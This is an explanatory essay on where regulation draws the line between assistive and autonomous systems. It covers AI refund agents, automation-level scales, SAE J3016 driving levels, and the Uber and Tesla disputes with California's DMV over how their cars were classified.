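# The line between assistance and autonomy in regulating AI agents

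## What the line between assistance and autonomy decides

Many laws and safety standards set light requirements, or none, for machines that assist a person, and heavier ones for machines that act by themselves. The maker of a car that helps its driver steer faces fewer requirements than the maker of a car that drives itself. Software that issues its own diagnosis must go through a review that software advising a doctor can avoid. Legislators and regulators are now deciding whether to apply the same distinction to AI agents, which are software that carries out tasks on someone's behalf.

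A shop might use an agent to handle refunds. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, checks the returns policy, works out the amount and drafts the refund. A clerk looks at the draft and presses send. Some months later, the shop changes one setting so that the agent sends the refunds itself and the clerk gets a list at the end of the day. The model, tools and returns policy don't change, and the agent makes the same mistakes as before.

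The change can have a large legal effect. Every regulation has a scope rule, which defines the products, firms or uses its duties apply to. If the rule covers only decisions that a machine makes without a person, the drafting agent falls outside it and the sending agent falls inside. The law's requirements, such as notice to the customer or a right to have a person review the decision, then apply from the day the shop switches the agent from drafting to sending.

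Commercial software already comes close to this example. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) covers additions to the customer service software of Amazon's cloud business. The switch between drafting and sending also has a counterpart in mining. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) describes a prototype for mine dispatchers in which an agent can suggest actions, act once a person approves, or act automatically within a bounded set of reversible actions. The mine chooses a setting for each agent and each type of situation, so the same installation can be assistive in some cases and autonomous in others.

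### What an AI agent is, and what agents do unattended

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans a series of actions and carries them out with tools on someone's behalf. A tool is anything the model can use to get information or change something, such as a database search, a program that runs code, an email account or a payment system. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the working cycle as gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome. The refund agent queries the courier's tracking system, finds that the parcel came back on Tuesday, and bases its next step on that. A chatbot that answers without using tools does not go through this cycle.

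Lassiter and Bent (2026) surveyed the field in *Defining AI Agents* and found no agreed definition of an AI agent, and the differences matter for law. They quote OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counted any AI system with tools that let it take actions. The refund agent that waits for a clerk is an agent under Anthropic's definition but arguably not under OpenAI's, which requires independence. A legislator who copied OpenAI's wording into a statute would draw the line between assistance and autonomy in the definitions clause, perhaps without noticing. Lassiter and Bent treat autonomy as only one of five dimensions on which a system can be more or less of an agent, alongside interaction with an environment, learning, goal-directed behaviour, and consistency over time.

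The most detailed recent figures on how much agents do unsupervised come from AI companies describing their own staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Its agents can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, and people still set the research priorities. Performance also varies widely with the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports later OpenAI figures, in which agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models).

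Ordinary firms seem to supervise agents more closely. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) cites a survey by Dynatrace, a company that sells monitoring software, in which people verified 69% of the decisions agents made and about half of the agent projects in large enterprises were still trials. A vendor's survey is weak evidence for the exact number, but it suggests that in late 2026 many agents are close to the line, doing most of a task while a person reviews the result.

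### Where levels of automation come from

The practice of grading machines by their independence began with research on undersea vehicles. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a technical report from a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reviewed how people control these vehicles from a distance, particularly their mechanical arms and sensors. Divers were reaching the limits of depth and safety, and nobody could build a robot reliable enough to work underwater alone. The practical answer was supervisory control, in which the machine acts by itself for short periods under restricted conditions while a person monitors it and occasionally steps in. In one system from the same laboratory, an operator taught an arm to unscrew a nut and put it in a box, started the routine with a button, and could take back control at any moment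 by pulling on the control stick.

Sheridan and Verplank described the possible divisions of labour in ten levels. The list below uses the shortened wording that later became standard and replaces the undersea vehicle with a refund desk.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the clerk does everything |
| 2 | Lists all the options, such as full refund, part refund, store credit or refusal |
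| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the clerk approves |
| 6 | Gives the clerk a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the clerk |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the clerk only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the clerk only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the clerk |

The drafting agent belongs at level 5 and the sending agent at level 7. Level 6 is harder to classify. A clerk who has ten minutes to stop each refund can prevent every error, which sounds like assistance, but if the clerk goes to lunch, every refund in the queue still goes out. A law with two categories has to divide the scale somewhere, and nothing in the ten levels marks the place. Sheridan and Verplank were describing design choices for engineers, and Sheridan later remarked, with some concern, that people had taken the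 levels more seriously than expected.

A second difficulty is that the scale gives one number to a whole system. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, addressed this by splitting a machine's work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each function has its own level of automation, so a designer can automate one heavily and leave another to a person. They wanted an objective basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far, because they thought automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing it.

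The scientific computing agent in *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) is highly automated in acquiring information but much less so in acting. It helps researchers manage workflows, which are chains of computing jobs that run on shared machines. It can read whatever it needs and edit files in the user's own workflow and data directories without asking. Before it writes anywhere else or submits a workflow to run, it stops at an approval step, where it waits for a person to allow the action. A single number for its level of automation would obscure this difference between reading and acting. Its developers intend to relax the approvals for a class of actions only on evidence that the agent can do them reliably without human correction.

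In the refund example, the agent acquires the information, analyses it and picks an outcome in the same way before and after the shop changes the setting. The setting changes only who carries out that outcome. Judging the agent by this last function therefore leads to the conclusion that there are two products, while judging it by the first three leads to the conclusion that there is one.

Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, trace the influence of both works through the driving levels in the standard SAE J3016 to the levels that researchers have since written for AI agents. Their own method for sorting agents by risk returns to separate scores for autonomy (how much human supervision an agent has), action authority (what the agent is able to do) and whether anyone can undo the result. An agent that runs all night unsupervised but can only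 read files scores high on autonomy and low on action authority, while one that can move money but needs a person's approval for every transfer scores the reverse.

### Four questions behind one line

When a rule's scope depends on the word "autonomous", its drafters often use that one word to settle four questions: who performs the task, who monitors it, who is responsible for harm, and which duties apply. The answers to these questions frequently differ.

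At the refund desk, the agent performs nearly all of the work even when the clerk presses send. If the agent wrongly concludes that a customer is owed nothing, it may draft no refund, so the clerk has nothing to approve. The agent has then decided that customer's case alone, although the shop would describe it as a drafting tool.

How closely a person monitors an agent can vary independently of how much the agent does alone. A clerk may closely watch an agent that sends refunds unaided and barely glance at the drafts of one that waits for approval. Anthropic's study includes evidence from its coding agent, Claude Code, in which users approve each action by default. Newer users turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with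 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, though the data run from late 2025 to early 2026 and cover one product, used overwhelmingly for programming. Either way, both groups had the same product, so if a scope rule counts approvals, the customer rather than the maker determines which side of the line it falls on.

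*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that people cannot approve each action in a long chain, and recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. Under this approach, a well-supervised agent might take hundreds of actions without approval. Judged by approvals alone, it would look more autonomous than a badly supervised agent whose user repeatedly clicks "allow".

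Responsibility for harm is a separate matter, and it can fall unfairly on the person nominally in charge. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) warns against turning people from active controllers into passive monitors when society still holds them responsible for the outcome. The clerk who used to work out refunds and now only monitors them is in that position. The law could leave the loss with the shop however the refund was issued, without first deciding whether the agent was autonomous. The position is less clear for people who send agents to spend their own money. Bramwell (2026), in *Can You Get Your Money Back*, calls the legal protections "murky" when an agent makes a mistake.

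Some duties don't depend on the line between assistance and autonomy. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that from January 2027, businesses in California must try to connect a customer stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes, or else call back. As described, the duty applies because the customer is dealing with a machine, and it seems to make no difference whether the machine is also allowed to pay refunds. Duties can also fall on different parties. Under the Singapore document, developers should build the mechanisms by which an agent pauses for human input, and deployers, the organisations that put agents to use, should choose the kind of oversight that suits their setting. A rule that only labels the whole product "assistive" would leave both jobs unassigned.

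### Self-classification, classification gaming and automation bias

Very often, the maker of a product decides which legal category it falls in, an arrangement called self-classification. This is practical because the maker knows the product best and a regulator rarely has the staff to examine every product before sale. But it also gives the decision to the party that will bear the cost of the more heavily regulated category. Voluntary schemes can work similarly. In the framework by Liu and colleagues, the person assessing an agent selects its autonomy level, which helps determine its risk tier.

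Classification gaming means describing or designing a product so that it lands in a lighter legal category without lowering the risk. A shop that adds an approval step to its refund agent is not gaming the classification if the clerk has time to read each draft and catches wrong refunds. The step makes the agent safer, and the law's drafters may have hoped to encourage such changes by offering a lighter category. But if the clerk has no time to think before pressing the button, the step changes the shop's legal position and does little to reduce the risk. The two cases can be hard to tell apart from the outside or from a product description.

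Much depends on what the person approving the agent's actions does. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called overreliance on automation "misuse" and linked it to failures of monitoring and to biased decisions. They listed workload and the machine's reliability and consistency among the factors that affect monitoring, so better agents may not make supervision easier. A clerk who has approved four hundred correct refunds this week has little reason to read the next one closely. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that automating an industrial process can expand the problems with its human operator, who stays responsible for abnormal conditions. For the refund clerk, those conditions are the few drafts that are wrong.

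## SAE J3016: how the driving levels separate Level 2 from Level 3

A driver whose car steers itself is in much the same position as the clerk who approves an agent's refunds, since both answer for work a machine does. For cars, a standard called J3016 sets out in detail what the person must do and where the task passes to the machine. SAE International, an association of automotive and aerospace engineers, first issued it in January 2014. The current version, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), is a joint revision with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It defines six levels, numbered 0 to 5, and the line between assistance and autonomy falls between Level 2 and Level 3.

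SAE J3016 is voluntary and is meant to describe systems rather than regulate them. But it lists answering "questions of scope" in laws, policies and regulations among its purposes. Regulators have used it this way, so its engineering definitions now help determine which carmakers have which duties.

### The driving task and who performs it

The levels divide up the *dynamic driving task*, which is everything someone must do in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic. It has six parts: steering, controlling speed, monitoring the surroundings, responding to what happens there, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn and signals. The task excludes deciding where to go, when to leave and which route to take, so a navigation system that picks the route automates none of it.

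Monitoring and responding together make up *object and event detection and response*. If a ladder falls off a van, the driver or the system has to notice it, recognise it as an obstacle, prepare to react, and then brake or steer. Any system that keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead can do a little of this, since it must at least detect the lane markings and the other car. SAE International calls the ability "limited" when there are events that the system can't recognise or respond to, so a driver has to complete the detection and response.

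The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions for which the maker designed a feature, such as motorways in fair weather at low speed. The *fallback* is the response when the system fails or the car leaves those conditions. A person may resume driving, or the person or the system may bring the car to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stop that reduces the chance of a crash.

A feature counts as driving automation only if it performs part of the driving task continuously. Automatic emergency braking acts only momentarily and doesn't change the driver's role, so it doesn't raise a car above Level 0. Conventional cruise control, which holds a speed without responding to traffic, doesn't either.

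| Level | Steering and speed | Detection and response | Fallback | Operating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: Driver assistance | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2: Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3: Conditional driving automation | System | System | Person, when the system asks | Limited |
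| 4: High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5: Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The system steers and controls speed at both Level 2 and Level 3, so cars at the two levels can look identical from outside. The levels differ in who completes detection and response. At Level 2, the driver does this and also supervises the system. At Level 3, the system performs the entire driving task while engaged, which makes it an automated driving system. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, called this distinction a "very bright line" in SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021). General Motors' Super Cruise lets people take their hands off the wheel, but by her account they are still driving. They have to watch for a car cutting in or a load falling off a truck, and the system may not warn them.

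Wendling also said that her committee had found no correct way to show detection and response in a graphic for car buyers. This part of the driving task separates Level 2 from Level 3, and it is the hardest part to see, both in a graphic and on the road.

J3016 calls the person in the driver's seat at Level 3 the *fallback-ready user*. This person doesn't have to monitor anything but must still be receptive to a request to take over. J3016 compares this to hearing a telephone ring, which people can do without watching the telephone.

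### One traffic jam at Levels 2, 3 and 4

In a joint project that began in 2013, six carmakers (Ford, General Motors, Mercedes-Benz, Nissan, Toyota and Volkswagen) examined how a single feature would work at three driving levels. Tellis's *Automated Vehicle Research (AVR) Project Deliverables* presents the results. In the example, the feature is steering and controlling speed in a traffic jam when a truck ahead drops debris on the road, a situation outside the feature's operational design domain.

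At Level 2, the driver is responsible for spotting debris in the road. The system need not recognise it and may drive straight at it without a warning. If the driver is reading a message at that moment, nobody is watching for it. The carmakers' one requirement of designers here is that the system must not encourage the driver to stop watching.

At Level 3, the same driver is allowed to read the message. The system has to monitor the road by itself, notice that it is reaching its limits, and ask for help early enough for someone who wasn't looking to take over. Under J3016, it continues driving for at least several seconds after the request. Wendling added that the system has to handle anything urgent before passing control to the person. It must therefore deal with debris that lands directly in front of the bumper, but it can leave a lane that stays blocked to the driver. Some cars will stop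 where they are if the driver never responds, but J3016 treats that as a separate precaution, not as part of the automated driving system's work. According to Tellis's slides, the method for bringing an inattentive driver back "requires invention".

At Level 4, the driver may sleep. The system deals with the debris or finds a safe place to stop, and it may keep control when handing it over would be dangerous. It can still suggest that the person take the wheel, but if the person doesn't respond, the car stops safely on its own.

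The three versions drive alike as long as nothing falls off a truck. The carmakers expected Level 3 to need much better sensing than Level 2, so the equipment would usually differ in practice, but the definitions don't guarantee it. J3016 gives minimum capabilities for each level, so a feature with sensing good enough for Level 3 is still Level 2 if the maker instructs the driver to watch the road. In the flow chart that Tellis's group drew up for designers, a feature that steers and controls speed is Level 2 if it requires the driver's supervision in normal operation, and the designer decides whether it does. The shop made the same kind of choice when it switched its refund agent from drafting to sending.

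### "Assigned, rather than measured"

Section 8 of J3016 explains how to read the levels. Section 8.1 states that the document imposes no requirements and does not rate how well a system performs. A feature that sometimes relies on a remote person for the fallback is Level 3, not Level 4, but this does not imply that it is "non-compliant" or "unsafe".

Wendling's example of a remote helper shows how fine the distinctions can be. A driverless car meets a double-parked vehicle and would have to cross a double yellow line to pass it, so it contacts the operations centre. The car is Level 3 if someone there steers it round the vehicle with a joystick, but Level 4 if that person sends instructions and the car carries them out.

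Section 8.2, the part of J3016 that matters most for law, describes levels in its heading as "assigned, rather than measured". They reflect the manufacturer's design intent, meaning what the manufacturer wants the feature to do in production. J3016 considers it impossible to specify a complete set of tests that would identify a feature's level. Track tests can show how a car reacts to obstacles, but not whether the manufacturer is relying on a driver to respond when the system doesn't. The carmakers' project met a similar difficulty. It produced preliminary tests for Level 2, which checked whether a driver could take over when the system couldn't manage a hazard, but none for Level 3 and above, partly because the possibilities were "virtually unlimited" and specific to each design.

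Poor performance doesn't change a level either. A Level 5 car that meets a road it can't drive is still Level 5. A person who falls asleep behind the wheel of a Level 3 car is still its fallback-ready user, and one who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver. The design and instructions determine these roles, whatever people then do. This is sensible for a glossary, because otherwise a car's category would change every time the driver looked away. But lawmakers who use the glossary to prevent crashes can't tell from a car's level whether anyone is watching the road.

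Design intent can also place a car at a higher level than its current use suggests. If a company plans to sell a Level 4 car, its prototype is Level 4 during road tests, even with a test driver who supervises and intervenes. SAE International says that classifying such a car as Level 2 is "incorrect". This rule prevents a company from using its test driver to claim a lower level, but applying it requires knowing the company's plans, which the company itself knows best.

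SAE J3016 treats its levels as nominal (8.3), so a higher number doesn't mean a better or more sophisticated feature. Elsewhere, the standard gives the example of airport shuttles, which have run at Level 4 on enclosed courses for decades, whereas a Level 3 feature for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is a much harder technical problem. Section 8.3 also rules out fractional levels such as 2.5, because they would make it unclear who does what. Under 8.4, each feature has exactly one level, but a car can have several features at different levels. It may operate at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 4 in the car park, using much of the same hardware.

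### "Level 2+" and "Level 2++"

Carmakers and their suppliers use fractional levels anyway. By 2021 several suppliers were promoting "Level 2-Plus" technology, to which Wendling responded, "There is no such thing as Level 2-Plus". Bierenkoven, in *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere*, describes a "Level 2++" system that Mercedes-Benz demonstrated in San Francisco in November 2026. The driver enters an address and keeps watch while the car drives there through city streets. Selected owners in California get it from December, and the rest of the United States in spring 2027. Carscoops' *Fiat And Maserati Introduce Level 2++ Hands-Free Driving Prototypes* (2026) applies the same label to two more brands.

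Even with these features, the cars are still Level 2. DeMattia's *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* reports that Mercedes itself still classes the city system as Level 2. A companion feature for approved highways works hands-free at up to 85 mph and can change lanes, overtake, merge and take exits. Standards bodies also treat hands-free driving as Level 2. A catalogue at Connected Automated Driving lists a standards document on "conditional hands-free driving systems" under partial driving automation, which is J3016's name for Level 2.

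The plus signs mark a real difference in capability. A car that can cross San Francisco does far more than one that keeps its lane, and J3016 does not grade capability within a level. But the driver's duty is identical in both cars, and anyone who reads "2++" as a position on the scale will think that the car is nearly Level 3 and that the driver has less to do. Wendling attributed the labels to marketing people who "play games with names" and trusted technical people to know the difference, but that does little to help buyers without technical knowledge.

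### How the levels entered American rules

In 2013 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency for vehicle safety, published its own vocabulary, which some people in the industry saw as a competitor to J3016. The federal transport department chose J3016 in its *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* of September 2016. Mobility Engineering Tech's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance* reports that the policy left manufacturers to determine the level of their own systems using SAE's definitions, for both test and production vehicles. NHTSA would review these designations and advise a manufacturer if it disagreed. The trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking credited the department's use of the levels with making J3016 the "de facto global standard".

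Carmakers classified their own systems under this policy, subject to a review that looks weak. The policy was guidance, and the department only asked carmakers to report voluntarily on how they followed it, though it said it might make the reports mandatory later. The current text of J3016 also gives a reviewer no decisive test. The agency could check whether a carmaker's stated intention contradicts its engineering records, owner's manual and advertisements.

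California requires a company to have a permit to test a vehicle at Level 3 or above on public roads, but not to test a Level 2 feature. The state's 2012 statute on autonomous vehicles covers technology that can drive without a person's active physical control or monitoring, and Department of Motor Vehicles regulations apply the term "autonomous" to Levels 3, 4 and 5. Uber and Tesla have each argued that some of their cars fell outside the rules because a person had to watch them. The J3016 committee had advised against the word "autonomous", noting that people use it for anything from all driving automation to Level 5 alone, and that some states use it for roughly Level 3 and above.

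Congress may attach a legal requirement to the line between Level 2 and Level 3. In *The Road Ahead for Autonomous Vehicle Regulation*, published in The Regulatory Review, Mark Fagan, who leads a policy initiative on autonomous vehicles at Harvard, describes federal involvement so far as limited to voluntary guidelines. He also outlines the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a House bill that would require manufacturers to submit safety cases, documents that explain why a vehicle is safe. The bill concerns "ADS-equipped vehicles", meaning those with an automated driving system. If it uses that term as J3016 does, a manufacturer would have to submit a safety case for a Level 3 traffic-jam feature but not for a Level 2 system that drives across a city.

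### A shared language and a poor scope rule

Much of the case for the levels is that they give people shared terms for their disagreements. Wendling, answering years of criticism, pointed out that "we couldn't even be having these arguments" without the framework. Disputes about the roles of human and machine in driving used to be confused by words like "self-driving", which may mean that no driver is present, that nobody is performing the driving task, or only that a system is performing some of it. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), an SAE report for the standard's tenth anniversary, traces how a terminology for engineers grew to cover the human roles in driving automation, and later fleet operations and remote assistance.

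Tellis's group also wanted the levels to guide car design, customer training and regulation, and argued that categories based on function clarify the driver's role in using a feature properly. Lawmakers deciding whether someone behind the wheel may read a book need the distinction between Level 2 and Level 3, as do driving instructors and writers of owner's manuals.

A scope rule for makers is meant to identify the products whose makers should have to show evidence of safety. The levels do this badly because they don't track risk. Taken literally, a rule that starts at Level 3 would cover an airport shuttle on an enclosed course but leave out a hands-free car at 85 mph. It would also treat a Level 2 system as equally safe whether its driver is alert or distracted, although the case with the distracted driver most needs attention.

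Makers also have an incentive to understate a feature's level. Wendling was confident that companies wouldn't mislabel their products, because a maker that sold a Level 2 feature as Level 3 would face serious liability and its competitors would probably expose it. Those risks are a good reason to expect few exaggerated claims, but they don't deter understatement. A maker that could meet Level 3 but declares Level 2 avoids the duties attached to automated driving and keeps a human supervisor to share the blame. It may also have honest reasons, such as doubts about its own system, so a low declaration doesn't prove that the maker is gaming the classification.

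Fagan considers Level 3 the hardest level to regulate, because policymakers must decide when the person has to intervene and who is liable after a crash. Moving the line up or down wouldn't remove that problem. He would keep the use of Level 3 to a minimum, which would push makers towards Level 4, where the person has no part in the driving, or back to Level 2, where the person has to watch everything. Britain's legislators wrote their own legal test.

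J3016 warns readers about most of this. It calls its levels technical rather than legal, disclaims any judgement of safety, and notes that "driver" and "operate" may have different meanings in law. The difficulty comes from attaching duties to the labels without adding a way to check them. A legislature could keep the vocabulary and still require makers of Level 2 systems to provide evidence of how well drivers supervise.

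The definitions are under revision. ISO's catalogue marks the joint text, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, as "to be revised", and DIN, the German standards body, lists a successor project with the same title that began in August 2023. The 2021 edition remains the working reference. ISO's *Road vehicles — Retrospective safety performance assessment for Automated Driving Systems*, an early-stage draft in June 2026, still relies on it to define an automated driving system. An engineering committee can move the line in any law that adopts whichever edition is current, but a law that cites a particular edition will keep the old line until legislators amend it.

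## Uber and Tesla in California: automated driving presented as driver assistance

California legislated on autonomous cars in 2012, before SAE International published its levels of driving automation. The statute, which LegiScan reproduces, defines autonomous technology as technology that can drive a vehicle "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator". It excludes cars whose systems only assist the driver, such as adaptive cruise control, lane keeping and traffic jam assistance. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the testing permits.

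A company developing a driverless car puts someone behind the wheel during road tests because the car isn't yet safe alone. Read literally, the definition doesn't cover such a car, because it lacks the capability to drive without monitoring, so the company can test it without a permit. The testing rules would apply only once the car no longer needed much testing. Yet the same statute requires a test driver to sit in the driver's seat "monitoring the safe operation of the autonomous vehicle", so the legislators plainly had supervised cars in mind.

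### Uber's week in San Francisco

On 14 December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco in Volvo sport-utility vehicles that it called self-driving, each with a person behind the wheel. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ordered it to stop the same day (Reed, 2016, *State forces Uber to stop testing self-driving vehicles*). The department's chief counsel threatened legal action unless Uber applied for a testing permit, which cost $150 and required proof of insurance (ITPro, *Uber's self-driving trial hits red light in San Francisco*). Twenty other companies, including Ford, Tesla and Google's parent company, already had permits, covering 130 cars. Permit holders had to send the DMV accident reports (Reuters, 2016, *Uber removes self-driving cars from San Francisco roads*).

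Uber kept driving, and two days later Anthony Levandowski, who ran its advanced technology group, told reporters that the company disagreed with the DMV's reading of the law. Uber argued that its cars weren't autonomous because they needed a driver who could take over at any time. *Uber defies California, keeps self-driving cars rolling* (2016) reports that Levandowski compared them with Teslas that had the optional Autopilot feature. The comparison was awkward for the state because both cars steered themselves while a person watched, and anyone could buy a Tesla and use Autopilot without a testing permit.

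The state attorney general also threatened Uber. On 21 December the DMV moved to revoke the registrations of 16 Uber cars, and Uber took them off California's roads. The department said it had issued the registrations improperly because the cars weren't marked as test vehicles, according to Thanawala's *Uber pulls self-driving cars from California roads* (2016). The DMV's director also offered to help Uber get a permit quickly, according to AFP's *Uber pulls self-driving cars from San Francisco* (2016). Uber replied that it would look for another place to use the cars and work toward "workable statewide rules".

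The state got the outcome it wanted without a ruling on what "capability" meant. It justified revoking the registrations by assuming that these were test vehicles, which was the point in dispute. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, had noticed the drafting problem years earlier in the Nevada regulations on which California modelled its statute. His *Uber must follow California's laws* calls Uber's argument "textually plausible but contextually untenable". In a comment to a reporter, quoted in Stanford CIS's *Uber fights self-driving law developed precisely for its situation*, he said the law would probably cover no car still in development if every developer read it as Uber did.

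Smith's argument from the law's purpose is convincing, but it left the law's wording in place for the next company to use. Revoking registrations was also practical only because Uber ran a small fleet of its own. It would be much harder against a carmaker whose customers owned the cars.

### Tesla's letters about City Streets

In 2020 Tesla gave a group of employees and customers a test version of City Streets, a feature that steers a car through junctions and urban traffic. The feature was part of a $10,000 package that Tesla sold as Full Self-Driving (FSD). The DMV had been asking about the technology since late 2019, and had reminded Tesla that the company had no permit to deploy autonomous vehicles. PlainSite, a website that publishes legal documents, obtained the correspondence and released it in March 2021.

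Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021) reports that Tesla's letter of 20 November 2020 listed road debris, emergency vehicles, construction zones, bad weather and unmapped roads among the things the software could not recognise or respond to. Tesla wrote that City Streets "continues to firmly root the vehicle in SAE Level 2 capability".

That list covered only present weaknesses, so Miguel Acosta, the head of the DMV's autonomous vehicles branch, asked what Tesla intended the final public release to do and which of the limitations would remain. EV Pulse reproduces his question.

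Eric Williams, a Tesla lawyer, answered on 14 December. Electrek's *Tesla's communications with DMV over Full Self-Driving are released* quotes his letter. Tesla expected the feature to stay "largely unchanged", without improvements that would "shift the responsibility for the entire DDT [dynamic driving task] to the system". The final release would therefore also be Level 2. Tesla promised to obtain any necessary permits before releasing features at Level 3 or above to the public.

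Acosta's staff raised the matter again in a call on 9 March 2021, according to notes the department later released in *Public Records Act Request* (California DMV, 2021). By then the pilot had 824 cars, 71 of them with non-employees, and they had driven over 153,000 miles in 37 states. The DMV asked how this fitted with statements by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, about reaching Level 5 by the end of the year. CJ Moore of Tesla replied that Musk's tweet did not match "engineering reality". Moore explained that to move to a higher level, the cars would have to go one or two million miles for each time a driver stepped in; the entire pilot had covered less than a sixth of even the lower figure.

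Moore treated the level as a measure of performance, which J3016 says it isn't, whereas Williams had written about intent. Tesla's answer was Level 2 on either reasoning, and in April the DMV wrote back recording that answer, "notwithstanding other public messaging from Tesla".

### The case for Level 2

Tesla had good grounds for classifying City Streets as Level 2. A car that can't recognise debris or an ambulance needs a driver to watch for them, as Level 2 requires. A higher label might also have been dangerous, because a driver who believed the car was at Level 3 would have thought they were allowed to look away.

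The state's regulations also supported Tesla. California DMV's *Adopted Regulatory Text* (2020) excludes driver assistance systems that can't perform the driving task for a sustained period without the "constant control or active monitoring of a natural person".

The DMV checked Tesla's account by watching demonstrations and consulting experts at the University of California, Berkeley. According to Hawkins in *California is 'revisiting' Tesla's Full Self-Driving beta in light of 'dangerous' videos*, the department found in November 2020 that the car "could not safely complete the entire task of driving on its own". It concluded that the feature was Level 2 and outside its rules.

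But the same would have been true of a driverless car early in its development. The need for a driver doesn't establish whether that person was using a finished product or helping to test an unfinished one. The regulations had the same weakness as the statute. They defined a test vehicle as one whose technology performs the driving task but needs a person to supervise it continuously, and then excluded systems that can't do the task without active monitoring, so a car's need for supervision could be grounds for either including or excluding it.

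### Widen and Koopman's argument from design intent

William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that Tesla's City Streets feature was automated driving rather than driver assistance. They made this case in *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation, Does Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta Release Comply with Law?* (2021) and in a shorter commentary for JURIST, *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?* (2021). They matched each part of J3016's definition of Level 4 with Tesla's own description of Full Self-Driving.

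| Element of Level 4 in J3016 | Tesla's description |
|---|---|
| Sustained driving | "short and long distance trips" |
| Within the conditions the system is designed for | "almost all circumstances" |
| By an automated driving system | The necessary hardware in all new cars, plus software updates |
| The entire driving task | Whole trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat" |
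| The fallback, with no expectation that a user will intervene | The same promise of "no action required" |
| Design intent | "The system is designed to be able to" make these trips |

They added that if Tesla did expect the driver to provide the fallback, the feature would drop only to Level 3, which still counts as autonomous. They also relied on section 8.2 of J3016, under which the presence of a test driver doesn't lower a prototype's level.

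Widen and Koopman gave Tesla's letters little weight because the November letter described current capabilities rather than intent, and the December letter was about a "final release". They warned that Tesla might never issue a final release and could keep the feature in beta indefinitely while offering it to nearly every owner.

They then argued that Tesla's customers did not legally count as testers. California allows only a manufacturer's employees, contractors or designees to test an autonomous vehicle, and by their reading a designee drives the manufacturer's car, not his or her own. On this reading, Tesla had already deployed its customers' cars, about 2,000 by September 2021, and it appeared to have neither sought nor received the permit required for deployment.

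The argument is stronger for the package than for City Streets. Tesla's description was about the future, and the same passage made unsupervised use depend on far greater reliability and regulators' approval. Tesla had also told the state in writing that it intended City Streets to remain at Level 2. Widen and Koopman reported finding no unambiguous statement to the DMV that the beta was Level 2. But the November letter, as quoted by The Deep Dive, goes on to say that City Streets "does not make it autonomous under the DMV's definition", and the notes of the March call are even clearer.

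The edition of J3016 also mattered, because the sentence about test drivers comes from the 2021 text, and California's regulations at the time referred to an earlier version that lacked it.

On the other hand, City Streets was the last feature Tesla had promised buyers of Full Self-Driving. If it stayed at Level 2, none of the promised features would make the car drive itself. Electrek saw no contradiction, because Tesla could finish the features first and take over responsibility in a later version, once the software was reliable enough. That is a fair reading of Tesla's plan, but it makes City Streets look like a stage in developing an automated driving system, which is roughly what Widen and Koopman alleged.

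### Smith's aspirational and functional levels

In *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"*, Smith (2021) accepts both descriptions by separating a system's *functional level* (what its developer assumes it can do now) from its *aspirational level* (what the developer hopes it will eventually do). Tesla's feature was functionally driver assistance and aspirationally automated driving. Tesla was therefore right that a driver had to supervise it, but this didn't settle whether the testing rules applied.

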